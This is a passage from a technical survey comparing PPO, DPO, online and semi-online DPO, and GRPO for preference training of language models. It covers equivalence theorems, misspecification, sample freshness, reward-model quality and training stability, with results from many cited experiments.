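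The same reasoning applies beyond this example. A policy's implicit reward has the same loss on the pairs as the policy has under DPO, and the policy is the best one for that reward. If the reference probabilities are all positive and the reward model can represent any function, PPO can therefore end up at any policy that DPO can, as long as that policy's probabilities are also all positive. Under these conditions, the theorem gives no reason to prefer PPO.

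Xu and colleagues accept much of this. They trace the problem to the narrow coverage of preference data and say that a reward model can also overrate unseen responses. They argue that PPO has an advantage because it computes the KL penalty on its own rollouts, which include responses missing from the dataset. In their simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

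The penalty's protection depends on how high the reward model's scores can go. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Importance of Online Data* that PPO also fails if an unseen response can receive an unlimited score, but in practice developers clip or normalise rewards. If every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because a log-ratio can grow without bound. The researchers conclude that DPO needs a reference model that covers every response any policy might give, whereas the two-stage method needs good coverage only of policies within that KL limit.

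The limit holds but is often very loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, a response's probability can rise by a factor of up to exp(20), or about 485 million. With β at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the factor is about 10⁴³. At such settings, the protection depends less on the theorem than on how the reward model scores unusual text.

Song and colleagues also tested adding this protection to DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels or reward model. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Poor control over the policy's own output therefore seems to be part of DPO's problem. HyPO still scored below earlier PPO results on the same task, which Swamy and colleagues take as a sign that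 the missing penalty doesn't fully explain the problem.

A more recent objection to DPO applies to PPO as well. Yang and colleagues point out that DPO can lower its loss while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, the true rewards differ by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The best policy for the objective that DPO and PPO share multiplies the relative probability of the chosen response by 148, so the rejected one remains almost seven times as likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method produces this policy too, and describe it as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The example is a reason to use a better reference model or a smaller β, but not to prefer PPO.

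### When the network can't represent the best policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this constraint can make DPO fail even with unlimited, error-free data.

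DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the preference labels among those the network can represent. If the network can't represent the true reward, the model is misspecified, and the result is a compromise that favours the most frequent comparisons in the data.

The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C.

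Since people prefer A to C, DPO raises θ until the implicit rewards of A and C differ by about 1, the true difference. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. With β at 1, the final probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward drops to 1.85. The two-stage method with an accurate reward model would instead set θ to about −1, which gives B a probability of 0.67 and raises the average reward to 2.42. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most pairs had compared A with B.

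The two-stage method avoids the error because its second stage weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so how often a comparison appears in the dataset no longer matters. This holds only if the reward model can represent the true reward, as Gopalan and colleagues assume.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. A penalty keeps these numbers to combinations that wouldn't change the policy reinforcement learning would choose. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to A and B and nothing to C. This accounts for the advantage that A and B share over C, which the policy can't express, so the policy only has to represent the difference between A and B, which it can. The researchers prove that AuxDPO finds the two-stage method's solution, up to a small error, when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the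 reference model.

In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with PPO, so whether it matches reinforcement learning on a real language model is still open.

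A reward model can be too limited as well, and then the advantage reverses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
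| **Policy network can't** | Two-stage method is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy and reward networks are both too limited but can represent the same reward functions, the two methods again perform equally well, in line with the equivalence theorem. Online DPO can outperform both in that case, but it can't always close the gap between them when only the policy network is too limited.

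Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large on a safety preference dataset, using another model's scores as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. Because the models were small and artificially limited, the experiment confirms the direction of each effect but not its size in ordinary training.

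Of the cases in the table, Shi and colleagues expect a limited policy network to be more common than a limited reward model, because the policy has the harder function to learn. At each token, it has to combine the reward with the reference model's probabilities for everything that might come next. Even if the reward depends on only a few features of a response, the resulting policy can depend on all the features.

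This also affects how much data each method needs. One constructed task has two-token responses and a reward that depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log(d) is about 345, so the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's if the constants were equal.

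However, the better rate belongs to a method that directly restricts the number of features in use, and this method is generally too slow to compute when there are many features. For a practical alternative, the researchers prove only that the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of k log(d)/n. The lower limit on DPO's error, which scales as d/n, applies only once n is around d² or more, where it is smaller than this square root. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. Razin and colleagues add that the construction uses unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for that particular reward. Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, in which an ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

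### The reply from DPO's defenders

DPO's defenders can accept all these theorems and still doubt that they matter much. The theorems describe networks that are too limited or datasets that are too small, and the two methods agree when the network is large enough and the data varied enough and plentiful. Every real network and dataset is limited to some degree, so the theorems apply, but they don't establish how large the gap is. That depends on quantities that are hard to measure in a large language model, such as how far the true reward lies from anything the policy can represent. A policy with billions of parameters has far more room than a one-parameter policy to avoid trading its best response against another.

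If limited networks cause the gap, it should shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge code, provides weak evidence of this. GRPO's lead over DPO fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. The experiment used verifiable rewards, so it concerns reinforcement learning in general, not learned reward models.

A theory that allows either method to win can be used to explain almost any result afterwards. For example, Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original 2023 experiments to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true reward in the film-review experiment.

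The experiments of Swamy and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they used ordinary networks and real preference data and still showed a gap. But both versions used DPO, so the results support adding a reward model and new samples but don't show that PPO is needed. A defender of DPO could adopt their procedure, which keeps DPO's simple loss but requires training a reward model and generating responses, two steps that DPO otherwise avoids.

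## The case that fresh samples matter more than the algorithm

The third position is that most of the difference people attribute to PPO and DPO comes from whether the policy trains on fresh samples, meaning responses it has just generated itself. When DPO uses a reward model and trains on fresh samples, it differs from PPO mainly in its loss and in having no value model. If it then performs as well as PPO, the choice of algorithm may matter less than whether the samples are fresh.

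Testing this requires keeping the loss fixed while changing where the responses come from. That is easy with DPO because its loss accepts pairs from any source, whereas PPO's loss works only with rollouts from a policy close to the current one.

Online DPO repeats at every training step what Swamy and colleagues did once. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the ones that the reward model scores highest and lowest form a new pair. Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds instead. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an option that takes less compute, which is to sample one batch of responses before training starts and mix the resulting pairs with existing data.

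### The same loss on old and new responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two sources of responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They trained with IPO, a relative of DPO. The IPO loss pulls the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

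Tang and colleagues used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained it on the original preferences, relabelled every pair with it, and later used it to judge the finished policies. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first used those pairs to train a preference model with 770 million parameters, the same size as the policy. This smaller model then labelled the policy's new responses, so both policies depended on the larger model's labels.

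One policy may beat another only because it has moved further from the SFT model, so the researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence from that model throughout training. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy over-optimized. At a given KL divergence, the online policy generally did better, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. Earlier work had, however, tuned that one setting on the summarisation data.

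Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap. The first was coverage, the idea that an online policy sees a wider variety of responses because it changes as it trains. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run almost exactly, so the test changed only the order. On three datasets the shuffled pairs brought little improvement over ordinary offline training, while on Chatbot Arena they came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. On most datasets, therefore, variety alone was not enough, and the policy also had to see each response at roughly the stage of training when it would have generated it.

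The second explanation was that the original responses were too poor. To test this, the researchers generated new pairs from the finished online policies, whose responses were much better, and labelled them with the large model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, even though that model was weaker. Such pairs are still fresh at the start of training because they resemble what the policy generates then.

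The evidence for the third explanation, classification accuracy, was mixed. The separate preference model ranked its training pairs correctly 70% to 90% of the time, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that ranked pairs more accurately didn't generate better responses, and the online policies generated the best responses despite ranking the dataset's pairs no better than chance. This counts against the policy's own accuracy as the cause, but the preference model's higher accuracy could still have helped the online policy.

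Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap between online and offline training came from using losses that push two responses apart. They replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair, and the online policy kept its lead except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online run, so coverage explained the gap better than it had with IPO. The effect of data order therefore depends on the loss, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters too.

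The last explanation tested was model size. Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters slowly narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and it's unclear from the trend whether much larger ones would. The experiments also used T5, an older family of models, and a simulated judge.

### The synchronisation interval

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested degrees of sample freshness between fully offline and fully online training. The team, at Meta, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Their system keeps two copies of the policy, one that generates responses and one that is trained. Every s updates, it copies the new weights to the generator.

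The number s is the synchronisation interval. When s is 1, every response comes from the current policy and training is online. When s is 10, some responses come from a policy that is nine updates old. In offline training the generator never changes, so s is infinite. Intermediate values give semi-online training, in which the generator can prepare a whole interval's responses in parallel.

The researchers used two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, they took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. GRPO used the same rewards but always trained online and on every response in the group.

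The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Math500 and the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges open-ended responses. The judge is GPT-4-1106 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Training | s | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
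| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO improved a little over half as much as online DPO. The methods with refreshed responses all scored between 57 and 59, even with 100 updates between refreshes. Their standard errors were just over one point, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

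The gap was larger on open-ended requests. Going from offline to online DPO added 30 points on AlpacaEval, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 8. With GPT-4o as the judge, both differences were smaller, but the gain from going online was still more than 20 points. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge but lower with GPT-4-1106. Offline DPO came last among the trained models on every benchmark and with both judges.

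Long intervals were riskier on these requests. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 updates covered the whole dataset once, and the researchers found an interval of 100 too unstable to use. An interval of 10 also lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points with GPT-4o as judge, though by less than 2 points with the other judge.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether GRPO had an advantage because it uses every response, while DPO uses only two. On mathematics, they paired every correct response with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO losses, which made no substantial difference.

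Fresh samples also improved only what the reward measured. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on open-ended requests and math problems together raised it to 57.3.

These results support the third position, but they don't settle the choice between PPO and DPO. GRPO has no value model, so its results don't establish how well PPO, which has one, would have done. The study also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference model during training, while offline DPO kept it frozen, so fresh samples may not account for the whole gap. On open-ended requests, the reference model stayed frozen in every run, so this difference doesn't affect that comparison.

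On open-ended requests, every method in the experiment learned from Athene-RM-8B's scores, including offline DPO, whose response pairs came from the starting model. The experiment therefore did not test DPO trained directly on human preference pairs, which, unlike online DPO, does not require a developer to build a reward model.

### What the reward model contributes

Online DPO usually adds both fresh responses and a separate reward model, so its advantage over ordinary DPO could come from either. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used single-turn conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and Pythia policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A larger model built from Mistral-7B provided the true preferences and judged the results.

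Offline DPO trained directly on the labelled pairs. For iterative DPO, the researchers first trained a separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. In each of three rounds, the policy then generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the pair that the reward model ranked furthest apart. Iterative DPO won more often at both sizes.

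The explicit model also evaluated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking the best and worst responses from sets of 2 to 16. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model that evaluates responses can be easier to learn than a policy that generates them. Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of iterative DPO's advantage they could get by using the explicit model without any new responses.

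Their method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but softens their labels. DPO treats each label as certain, even when people would disagree about the pair. DP3O instead trains the policy's implicit reward towards the probability

target = α + (1 − α) × (explicit model's probability that the chosen response wins)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the explicit model gives the chosen response a 70% chance and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.85. If the policy's implicit reward puts the chance at 0.6, the update widens the margin between the two responses. If it puts the chance at 0.9, the update narrows the margin, whereas DPO would widen it further. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

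The next table shows average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. For the second and third rows, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels.

| Reversed labels | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With correct labels, DP3O closed half the gap in win rate between DPO and iterative DPO, but only about a third of the gap in true reward. True reward rose by 1.22 over the SFT model with DPO, 1.39 with DP3O and 1.71 with iterative DPO. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the time.

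DP3O improves on DPO without using new responses, so fresh samples can't explain its gain. Softer labels alone don't explain it either, because results were worse when Zhang and colleagues took the probabilities from an implicit reward instead of the explicit model. The rest of iterative DPO's advantage may come from fresh responses, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

In the shuffling experiment at Google DeepMind, a separate preference model labelled the shuffled pairs, yet on most datasets offline training on them still fell well short of online training. Labels from a separate model were therefore not enough to match online training in this experiment, although fresh responses do not fully explain the results of the DP3O experiment either.

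The rows with reversed labels show that iterative DPO depends more on its judge. With 45% of labels reversed, its win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third, as each round trained the policy on more of the judge's mistakes. DP3O did better, probably because a noisy judge's probabilities still carry some information about its uncertainty, which iterative DPO discards when it turns them into hard labels.

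A weak judge can also give high win rates to a policy that has got worse. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters with several judges. With DeBERTa-v3-large, a weak judge chosen as a stress test, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Stronger judges gave lower win rates and generally smaller losses in accuracy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggests that online DPO with a weak labeller may do poorly unless the developer keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes.

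### Other tests from 2026

Evidence from outside language suggests that fresh samples help even when the loss stays the same. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a model of protein structure, with a limited number of labels from a trusted scorer. With 100 labels, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached a score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The scorer judged the new samples directly, so its labels added new information.

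In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO by 3 to 19 points on all five measures for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Supervised fine-tuning instead did better on the fixed dataset, mainly because the dataset's preferred images were better than those the model generated during training. Supervised fine-tuning imitates its examples, so it benefits from good ones whatever their source, while a preference loss can learn from comparing two poor ones.

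*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared the effect of fresh samples with that of the loss function by training Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO, which trains on fresh samples from the model, scored 58.0%, while offline DPO scored 49.1%. None of the 20 versions of the DPO loss was significantly better than the original. Li concluded that online training accounts for about 9 points and the choice of loss for about 1.

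The 9-point lead comes from a comparison that changes both the loss and the source of the responses, so it overstates the effect of fresh samples alone. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of the online method, 34.0% to 32.5%, and Li didn't run the online method on the two larger models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters were within about half a point of one another.

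Meta tested both factors on users of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The model had 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in the other experiments. One test compared training on prompts from the latest model's conversations with training on prompts from earlier models' conversations. The newer prompts raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, by 10.6%, and engagement breadth, which reflects how many people engage and how regularly, by 1.6%.

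In a second test, GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% over online DPO, and Meta switched to it. The algorithm therefore mattered about as much for breadth as the freshness of the prompts. The first test varied the age of the prompts, not of the responses, so it supports the third position only by analogy. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the responses. The test at Meta that paired every correct response with every incorrect one found no such benefit, but its rewards only marked responses as right or wrong. A reward model's finer scores may give GRPO more information.

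*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a strong version of the third position. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as ordinary examples. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a synthetic counting problem. On the same prompts, GRPO scored 77.8%, while fine-tuning on samples from the starting model scored 66.9%. Resampling from the current policy over three rounds raised the fine-tuning score to 70.1%, closing only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

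More frequent resampling might have closed more of the gap, since GRPO refreshed its responses 300 times. GRPO also learns from incorrect responses, which rejection sampling discards. DPO learns from rejected responses too, so the result is weaker evidence of how online DPO would compare with GRPO. Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with random rewards. Accuracy fell from 67.3% before training to 47.7%, even though every response was fresh.

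Fresh samples are also limited to what the policy can already produce. When Chaudhry allowed 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98% of 100 problems and the GRPO models about 96%. Training had made correct answers more reliable without enabling the models to solve new problems. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a general limit of online preference training. Older responses or those from another model can therefore still be useful. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that they sometimes work better for DPO than the policy's own fresh samples, depending on how far the policy's preference training has progressed.

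The algorithm also affects how fresh the samples need to be. DPO tolerated an interval of 100 updates on mathematics in the experiments with Llama, but GRPO can be more sensitive. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO lost accuracy when its responses were 16 updates old, and training collapsed at 32. A modified version of the algorithm remained stable at both delays. With Qwen3-8B and a delay of 16, it scored 53.7%, almost matching ordinary GRPO's 53.8% with fresh responses. Lower learning rates also help. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that doubling the synchronisation interval roughly halves the highest stable learning rate.

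## Which method trains more stably

Stable training can mean that training doesn't collapse, that its result doesn't depend on settings and data that are hard to get right, or that quality holds up as training continues. PPO collapses more easily than DPO and has more settings to get wrong. DPO's loss usually falls smoothly, but the quality of the resulting policy depends heavily on how well the preference pairs suit the starting model. With either method, quality eventually declines if training moves the policy far enough from the starting model.

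### PPO's settings

A badly configured PPO run can leave the policy worse than the SFT model it started from. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B, a model for programming, on APPS, a set of coding problems at three levels of difficulty. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain what happened. Basic PPO with a batch size of 64 cut the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. The researchers then added three changes, each on top of the last:

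| | Dialogue (reward) | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

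The last column gives the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The dialogue runs used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and their scores come from a reward model not used in training.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Advantages of 6, −2, −2 and −2 become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and multiplying every reward by ten would give the same result, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. Larger batches average out more of the noise. The moving reference model, a slowly updated average of recent policies, replaces the frozen SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on difficult tasks. With a moving reference, however, the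 KL penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the SFT model.

Basic PPO already worked on dialogue, and the three changes together added only 0.012 to the reward. PPO's sensitivity to settings therefore depends a good deal on the task. The changes were added one after another in a single order, so the table doesn't show what each would do alone.

Some of PPO's requirements are easy to miss because they look like ordinary programming choices. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 such details when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarisation. One is the handling of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token different probabilities in two passes. This moves PPO's ratio away from 1 before the first update, when it should be exactly 1, and makes the KL penalty unreliable. Another is the handling of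 summaries that reach the length limit without ending. The reward model was trained to score only finished text, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless, and the code assigns a reward of −1 instead.

With these details in place, PPO worked at the larger model sizes without a learning-rate search. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, and trained with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

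Two of the runs at 1 billion parameters failed. Their net reward was higher than usual, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some summaries were long strings of words without spaces. The cause may be the 1-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones.

### The value model on long responses

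Huang and colleagues followed the usual practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this can make PPO fail on mathematics problems that need a long chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began.

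The problem arises because a reward model is trained only to score complete responses, and it tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off earlier. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the score was −4.87 near the start of a summary and 0.65 at the end. A value model with the same bias predicts a higher value as the response goes on, even when the response is no better than expected. Each rise produces a positive δ. A token's advantage adds up the δs from that token onward, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages, and training shifts towards short responses.

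A second problem is that the weights shrink with distance, usually by a factor of 0.95 per token. Huang and colleagues' summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and at that distance about 7% of a reward given at the end reaches the value model's training target. At 1,000 tokens, practically none does, so the value model can't learn how the start of a long response affects the result.

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance corrected both problems. They first trained the value model on responses from a fixed SFT policy until its predictions were accurate. During PPO, they used a factor of 1 for the value model so that the full reward reached every token, but could still use 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise. The score on problems from a difficult school competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either correction lowered the score. The corrections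 didn't change PPO's objective, so the implementation had caused the original failure. This was hard to foresee because both defaults had worked on shorter responses.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

Many developers now leave out the value model, as GRPO does. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they found no general way to obtain reliable value models at scale. They define stable training as steady improvement in both reward and benchmark scores, without abrupt shifts inside the model. Dropping the value model doesn't guarantee stability, and they trace the remaining instability to two causes.

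The first is a mismatch between two pieces of software. Developers generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and update the policy with another. Even with identical weights, the two compute slightly different probabilities. The other cause is stale rollouts, which come from an older version of the policy. Both affect the ratio that the algorithm uses for each token:

(new probability in training) / (old probability in sampling) = (old in training / old in sampling) × (new in training / old in training)

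The first factor on the right measures the mismatch and the second measures staleness. Zheng and colleagues show that optimising token by token closely approximates optimising the reward for whole responses only if both factors stay near 1. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.0001. The true ratio for the response is the product, 1.105, and the approximation gives 1.100. If every token's ratio is 1.001, the true ratio is 2.72 but the approximation gives 2.00.

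They tested this analysis on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. When every update used fresh rollouts, a basic algorithm with a correction for the mismatch was the most stable. When they split each batch of rollouts over several updates, they needed both clipping and a technique that keeps the same experts active during the update as during sampling. Once training was stable, models first fine-tuned on different data reached similar final scores.

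Other research suggests that software alone can destabilise training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a system that has no mismatch between training and inference, and finds that the mismatch alone can destabilise runs under many setups. Careful combinations of existing corrections came close to the mismatch-free system. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that in a trillion-parameter model, small differences grew during training until benchmark scores stopped rising. As a partial remedy, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends a different 16-bit number format, which developers can often enable by changing one setting.

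Some collapses have no such cause. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), GRPO rewarded short correct answers and, in some runs, also penalised long incorrect ones. All three non-zero penalties led to collapse, even the smallest, which was a tenth of the largest. A run without the penalty also collapsed when it started from a different initialisation, so a configuration that works once may fail the next time. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) points out that failures often appear only after long training, when developers have used most of the compute.

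Most of these experiments used GRPO or similar algorithms with verifiable rewards, so they don't measure how often PPO with a learned reward model fails. Mismatch and stale rollouts can still affect PPO because it uses the same kind of ratio. Offline DPO avoids both problems because it generates no rollouts.

### How much DPO depends on its data

DPO can still make a policy unusable. On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues' DPO model stopped writing any correct programs. More often the policy remains usable, but its quality varies widely with the starting model and the choice of preference pairs.

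Xu and colleagues measured this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 questions with two responses each. Separate labels record which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. The researchers combined these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Helpfulness in the table is relative to the model that the dataset's creators released.

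| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| + SFT on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| + removal of pairs with two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| + removal of pairs with two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on the safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

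Making the reference model more like the source of the pairs, as the derivation of DPO assumes, gave the first improvement. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses then raised both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs with two safe responses raised safety by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5, which makes sense because those were the only pairs whose label depended on helpfulness.

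PPO didn't have this trade-off. It reached 99.5% safety from the weaker starting model and still scored well on helpfulness. Additional fine-tuning made it more helpful but left safety almost unchanged. Iterative DPO, which used new responses and a learned reward model, matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful, so new responses solved only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues didn't run PPO with a reward model trained on the filtered pairs, so the comparison shows that PPO depended less on the starting model, but not how much it depends on the choice of pairs.

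### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1 and −6. In the second case, the chosen response is only 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model, and the lost probability has moved to other responses that may not be in the data.

This often happens in practice. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO on summaries, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses generally fell. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

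Their simplest experiment trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". On average across ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards answers such as "Maybe" and "No". The models had so little to learn that neither limited capacity nor conflict between training examples can explain these results.

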